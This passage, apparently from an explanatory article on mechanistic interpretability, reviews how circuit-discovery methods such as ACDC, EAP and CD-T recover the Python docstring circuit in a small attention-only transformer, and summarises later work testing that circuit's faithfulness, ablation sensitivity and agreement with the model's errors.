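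EAP cannot use the KL divergence. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum possible value, so the slope there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used the logit difference for the docstring task instead.

EAP had the highest AUC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL had the highest on the other. The tasks were docstrings and two GPT-2 small tasks, the John-and-Mary sentences and comparing years.

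The docstring model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, so they also used it to check EAP's estimates. The estimated and actual effects were weakly correlated ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The estimates were worst for edges from the input embeddings. When they gradually moved one of those activations from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference followed a curve, and a straight line drawn from the clean end overshot it.

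EAP can score well despite this because AUC depends only on the order of the edges. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of two without lowering the score if the important edges still rank highest. ACDC remained useful as a second stage. On docstrings, running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges matched the answer key better than EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) still describes a trade-off between the computation ACDC needs on large models and EAP's tendency to miss interactions between components.

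*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* introduced a method, CD-T, that uses neither patching nor gradients to score heads. It splits a head's output into two parts, $\beta + \gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the head's average output on corrupted prompts, and $\beta$ is the deviation from that average on the current prompt. Fixed rules carry the two parts forward through each later layer and keep track of how much of every activation derives from $\beta$. The relevance of a source head $s$ to a set of later heads $T$ is then

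$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\|\beta_t\|_1}{\|\gamma_t\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The search starts from the output, picks the most relevant heads, makes them the new targets and works backwards. It takes seconds, where ACDC often takes hours.

CD-T's AUC of 97% is an average over the same three tasks, not a result for docstrings alone, and it isn't comparable with ACDC's 0.982. The researchers scored heads instead of edges, and they counted all eight listed heads as correct, including 0.2 and 0.4. For those two heads, $\beta$ should be close to zero, so CD-T has little basis for finding them. The researchers report that EAP did slightly worse than CD-T on the other two tasks, but they report no such shortfall on docstrings.

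They also kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly, about 60 to 65% of them. On that easier set, the full model's mean logit difference was 3.66, compared with 0.48 in the ACDC experiments. The circuit CD-T found scored 3.24, between the eight-head circuit (2.88) and the eleven-head circuit (3.52), and chose the right name 57% of the time.

The researchers give the size of this circuit as 31.3% of the model, or ten heads, but their list contains 1.4 twice, so it has only nine distinct heads. Head 2.0, which marks the answer in the definition, is missing, though the repeated entry may be a misprint for it. The list does include head 0.0, one of the two heads whose removal helps the full model. The relevance measure ignores sign, so it can select heads that work against the right answer.

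### The task and ACDC since 2025

Docstring completion is no longer always included among the standard tasks. It is not one of the sixteen built-in tasks in CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The library's six discovery methods classed as stable include ACDC and CD-T, but the recommended default is EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean activations.

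Scoring has also moved away from comparing circuits with those people found by hand. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, gives higher scores to circuits that preserve a model's performance with as few components as possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG, has the best average result on MIB.

ACDC is still a common baseline. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares a new method for mapping a network's connections with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), those three methods recovered more of the known edges than a new learned method when circuits could be no larger than the true one.

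Recent work has also shown that ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges, because each removal changes the graph on which it tests the next one. Conmy and colleagues had already shown this in a toy model of an OR circuit, where ACDC discarded the first of two equivalent heads and kept the second. They had also noticed that visiting the heads of each layer in ascending order gave better results on an induction task.

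*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order in which ACDC visits heads affects the circuit it finds for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2. Heads within a layer operate in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary. The researchers shuffled their order while holding the threshold fixed. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average and about 91% accuracy, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, out of 608 that appeared in at least one. When the researchers replaced the removed activations with zeros, 302 edges appeared in all the circuits, out of 6,951 that appeared in at least one.

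Their paper uses docstring prompts in other experiments, but on GPT-2, so those results are not direct evidence about the circuit in `attn-only-4l`. The ordering problem could still affect the recovery of this circuit wherever two of its connections can substitute for each other. A single ACDC run cannot reveal such a pair, because it removes one connection and the other then appears necessary.

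## How much of the model's behaviour does the circuit explain?

Replacing the activations of the other 24 heads with their averages leaves an eight-head circuit that reproduces most of the model's correct answers but little more than a third of its mistakes. Replacing them with activations from another prompt makes the circuit lose many of the correct answers too. The descriptions of individual heads also don't necessarily apply to other text, where head 1.4, for example, behaves quite differently.

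### Head 1.4 outside the task

Head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head in the function definition and as an induction head in the docstring. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak used very short prompts to find out what determines which role it plays. Each prompt had the BOS marker, a chosen token, three different words, and the chosen token again. From the last token, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head to the third.

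With `param` as the chosen token, head 1.4 attended like an induction head. It did the same with a newline followed by six spaces, which plays the role of `param` in another docstring style. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma and the few tokens before it. The pattern for an equals sign was similar, but with less attention to the current token. With most other words, such as `lemon` or `oil`, it attended only to BOS, which Heimersheim and Janiak interpret as the head being inactive.

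The head's behaviour depends on more than the current token. When the researchers replaced the third word in the comma prompt with an equals sign, the head switched to induction. They suspect that this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`.

In November 2023, Janiak and colleagues followed this up on ordinary text, using 5,000 prompts sampled from the model's training data. They sorted about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention weights by behaviour, where each row holds one token's attention to everything before it. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, but many rows fitted no category. For newlines followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of the rows fitted none. In many of these, the head seemed to attend from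 one line's indentation to that of an earlier, more deeply indented line.

The researchers then wrote prompts that brought out three of the behaviours, and forced the head to attend only to BOS at the position where each behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction | Mean probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attention to larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
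| Previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect, so the model was relying on the head at that point in the text. Because the researchers designed the prompts around the behaviours, the numbers measure how much the model can depend on each behaviour, not how often it does. The researchers suggested that one head has many jobs because this saves parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on explaining how the head switches between them.

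None of this contradicts the docstring account, which requires head 1.4 to do two particular things at particular positions. But the labels describe behaviour on the docstring task, so someone who found head 1.4 active in a different kind of text could not assume that it was doing induction there.

### Three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They took their setup from the ACDC project, so they presumably tested the 37-edge version of the docstring circuit.

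Their equivalence test starts from the idea that a perfect circuit and the full model should each beat the other about half the time. If $\Delta(x)$ is the circuit's logit difference on prompt $x$ minus the model's, the test asks whether

$$\left| P(\Delta(x) > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1 ,$$

which means that the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The docstring circuit won on 10%, so it failed clearly.

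The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remainder's score on a prompt would carry no information about the full model's score on that prompt. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. Only about 1% of the shuffles produced at least as much dependence ($p = 0.01$), so the docstring circuit failed this test too. Because the test detects any kind of dependence, the leftover information could be in heads that work against the correct answer as well as in heads that support it.

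The minimality test checks whether every edge in the circuit does something. The researchers removed each edge, measured the average change in the score, and compared it with the change from removing an edge on a random path that they had added to the circuit. Their main results list the docstring circuit as passing. However, in an appendix to the same paper, the only circuits listed as passing are the induction circuit and two synthetic circuits that the researchers had compiled into small models. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. This casts some doubt on whether the docstring circuit passes minimality, the only strict test it is reported to pass.

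These standards are demanding. None of the four circuits from trained transformers passed the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passed the independence test, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones built from random paths between input and output. The docstring circuit was more faithful to the model than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. If they tested the 37-edge version, which has under 3% of the edges, those random circuits were more than ten times its size.

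Removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model, but not significantly more than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model. The docstring circuit was the only one of the four to fail this second comparison, possibly because some of those random circuits overlapped with it. If all its edges are essential, losing a few could do as much damage as losing them all. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

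### The effect of the ablation method

All of these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much this choice affects the docstring circuit's scores. They repeated the original test with edges as well as heads, and with and without restricting the circuit to the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had described. They also compared resample ablation with mean ablation, which uses an average over many corrupted prompts.

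When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. They point out that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more if they had mean-ablated edges, and much less if they had resample-ablated them. Restricting the circuit to the stated positions also changed the results considerably. The scores were low, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. The probability of the correct answer also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

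Part of the difference between the two replacement values may come from the argument names in the corrupted prompt. When a head's activation is replaced with one from another prompt, the head can still make the model more likely to predict that prompt's argument names. An activation averaged over many prompts favours any single name less strongly.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, provide striking examples. They combined 1,000 clean docstring prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every possible way, which gave a million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's under resample ablation. The mean was 3.91 and the maximum 12.07. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, whose definition was `def image(self, key, file, filename, files, line, expected)`. In all seven, the circuit's top answer was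 `file`, a name that did not occur in the clean prompt. One of those clean prompts had the arguments `code, instance, create, size, sub, run` and already documented `create` and `size`. The model chose `sub`, more than four logits ahead of anything else, while the circuit chose `file`.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that components outside the circuit play a strong role, perhaps only on certain inputs. Their free pairing is harsher than the original benchmark, which matches each clean prompt with a similar corrupted one. With matched pairs, the mean divergence fell to 1.38, but the maximum was still 9.97. The errors also changed character, and in most of the worst cases the circuit chose an argument from the clean prompt. In one, the docstring had covered `file` and `server`, the model correctly chose `values`, and the circuit chose `server` again. That is an answer ordinary induction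 could give, as if the last documented name had reached the end of the prompt but the lookup in the definition had failed. The researchers could not confirm any general explanation of which docstring prompts go wrong.

The ablation method can also affect which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a 24-edge version of the docstring circuit and made variants of equal size by swapping some of its edges for others. They then checked whether the variant that more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts also had the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence. The worse variant got the better score in 5.6% of pairs under resample ablation, 12.7% under mean ablation and 18.6% when zeros replaced the missing activations. The comparison favours resampling somewhat, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling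 to decide which variant was better. In the misranked pairs, the variant with the better score agreed with the model less often by a fairly small margin, averaging between 1.5 and 5.5 percentage points.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

The full model often gets the docstring task wrong, and an explanation of its behaviour should cover those cases too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using 10,000 prompts from the ACDC project's generator. They counted the highest-scoring of 14 candidate names (the correct one and 13 distractors) as the model's choice. The model was right on 6,464 prompts and wrong on 3,536.

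They first calculated a conventional faithfulness score. Let $\bar m$ be the average margin, meaning the logit difference over the 14 candidates. Then

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\emptyset}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\emptyset},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit, with everything ablated. A circuit scores 1 if its average margin equals the model's, and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

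An average can match even when the individual answers do not. Take four invented prompts with these margins:

| Prompt | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | Yes, both right |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes, both right |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | No, only the circuit is right |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | No, only the circuit is right |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The two means are equal, so $F = 1$ whatever the empty circuit scores. But the model gets half the prompts wrong, while the circuit gets them all right. The means match because the circuit's leads are smaller than the model's on the first two prompts and larger on the others.

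Zhang and colleagues therefore counted matching answers separately for the two groups of prompts. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong name. If the model wrongly predicts `option`, a circuit that predicts `shape` or `files` does not reproduce the error, even though `shape` is correct.

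| Circuit | Ablation | $F$ | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight heads | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight heads | Resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | Mean | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | Resample | 0.918 | 71.7% | 56.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | Mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | Resample | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% |

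Under mean ablation, the eight-head circuit has an almost perfect score on the conventional metric, $F$, but it gives the model's answer on only 62.5% of all prompts when the two groups are weighted by their size. The EAP-IG circuit has a mediocre $F$ of 0.651 and gives the model's answer on 67%. $F$ therefore ranks the eight-head circuit higher, even though it matches the model less often.

With resample ablation, the eight-head circuit gives the model's answer on 44% of prompts. Its agreement with the model falls by 30 percentage points on prompts the model gets right and rises by only 3 on prompts the model gets wrong. The gap between the two rates therefore narrows from 41 points to 8, but this is hardly an improvement because nearly all of the narrowing comes from lost agreement.

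Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant learned to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. This raised the eight-head circuit's correct agreement to about 82%, but its error agreement only to 42.5%. A poor choice of replacement value is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the circuit fails to reproduce many of the model's errors.

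The circuit reproduces the model's errors less often than its correct answers, and only a small part of this gap is explained by errors being close calls that any small disturbance could tip the other way. The researchers paired almost every error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. Under mean ablation, the eight-head circuit still reproduced 72.9% of those correct answers and 35.8% of the errors.

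The circuit reproduces 35.8% of the model's errors, compared with about 7% for picking at random from 14 names. Since the mover heads only moderately favour the right name, it makes sense that the circuit would share some of the model's wrong preferences.

The EAP-IG circuit shows that a partial circuit can reproduce the model's errors about as well as its correct answers, but it has several advantages. It keeps more than a third of the model's connections, which also makes it much harder to read as an algorithm. Its search compared the circuit with the model's full output on 3,000 prompts, about a third of which the model got wrong, so reproducing wrong answers improved the circuit's score. ACDC had the same objective, and its error agreement under mean ablation was 53.3% with 129 edges and 37.2% with 52. The 52-edge circuit did about as badly on errors as the circuit found by hand.

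Zhang and colleagues did not trace the source of the missing docstring errors, but they did so for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. There, adding 63 outputs of particular heads at particular positions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by less than half a percentage point. In the docstring model, heads 0.0 and 2.2 are plausible sources, since they lower the full model's accuracy and the eight-head circuit omits both. Even a circuit with high error agreement might compute the same answers differently from the full model, so the researchers treat the measure as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

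### What Heimersheim and Janiak had already conceded

Heimersheim and Janiak believed they had found most of the core mechanics, but they did not present the circuit as complete. They listed the work they had left undone, including a test of the model with only the connections they had described. The weak performance of the 37-edge version, and the low scores that Miller and colleagues found at the stated token positions, suggest that this test was the most serious omission.

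They also named causal scrubbing as a stricter test, but had not run it. This method replaces activations with ones from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies that the change should not matter. For example, the circuit supposedly ignores the first documented name, `state`. The prediction should therefore stay about the same if head 1.4's output at the final `param` is taken from a prompt that has a different name in place of `state` but still has `size` on the next line. Causal scrubbing checks each head's proposed role, whereas the tests above check only which heads or edges a circuit needs.

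Heads 0.1, 1.0, 2.2 and 2.3 remained unexplained. Heimersheim and Janiak also noticed many minor mechanisms that each improved performance a little, which fits the later finding that the model keeps some task-relevant information when the circuit is removed.

The low error agreement is a newer criticism. In 2023 the researchers measured how often the circuit found the correct name, and a circuit can score well on that measure by being right where the model is wrong. They also did little to test whether other models contain the same mechanism, reporting only "some initial success" with three- and four-layer models of similar size that have MLPs.
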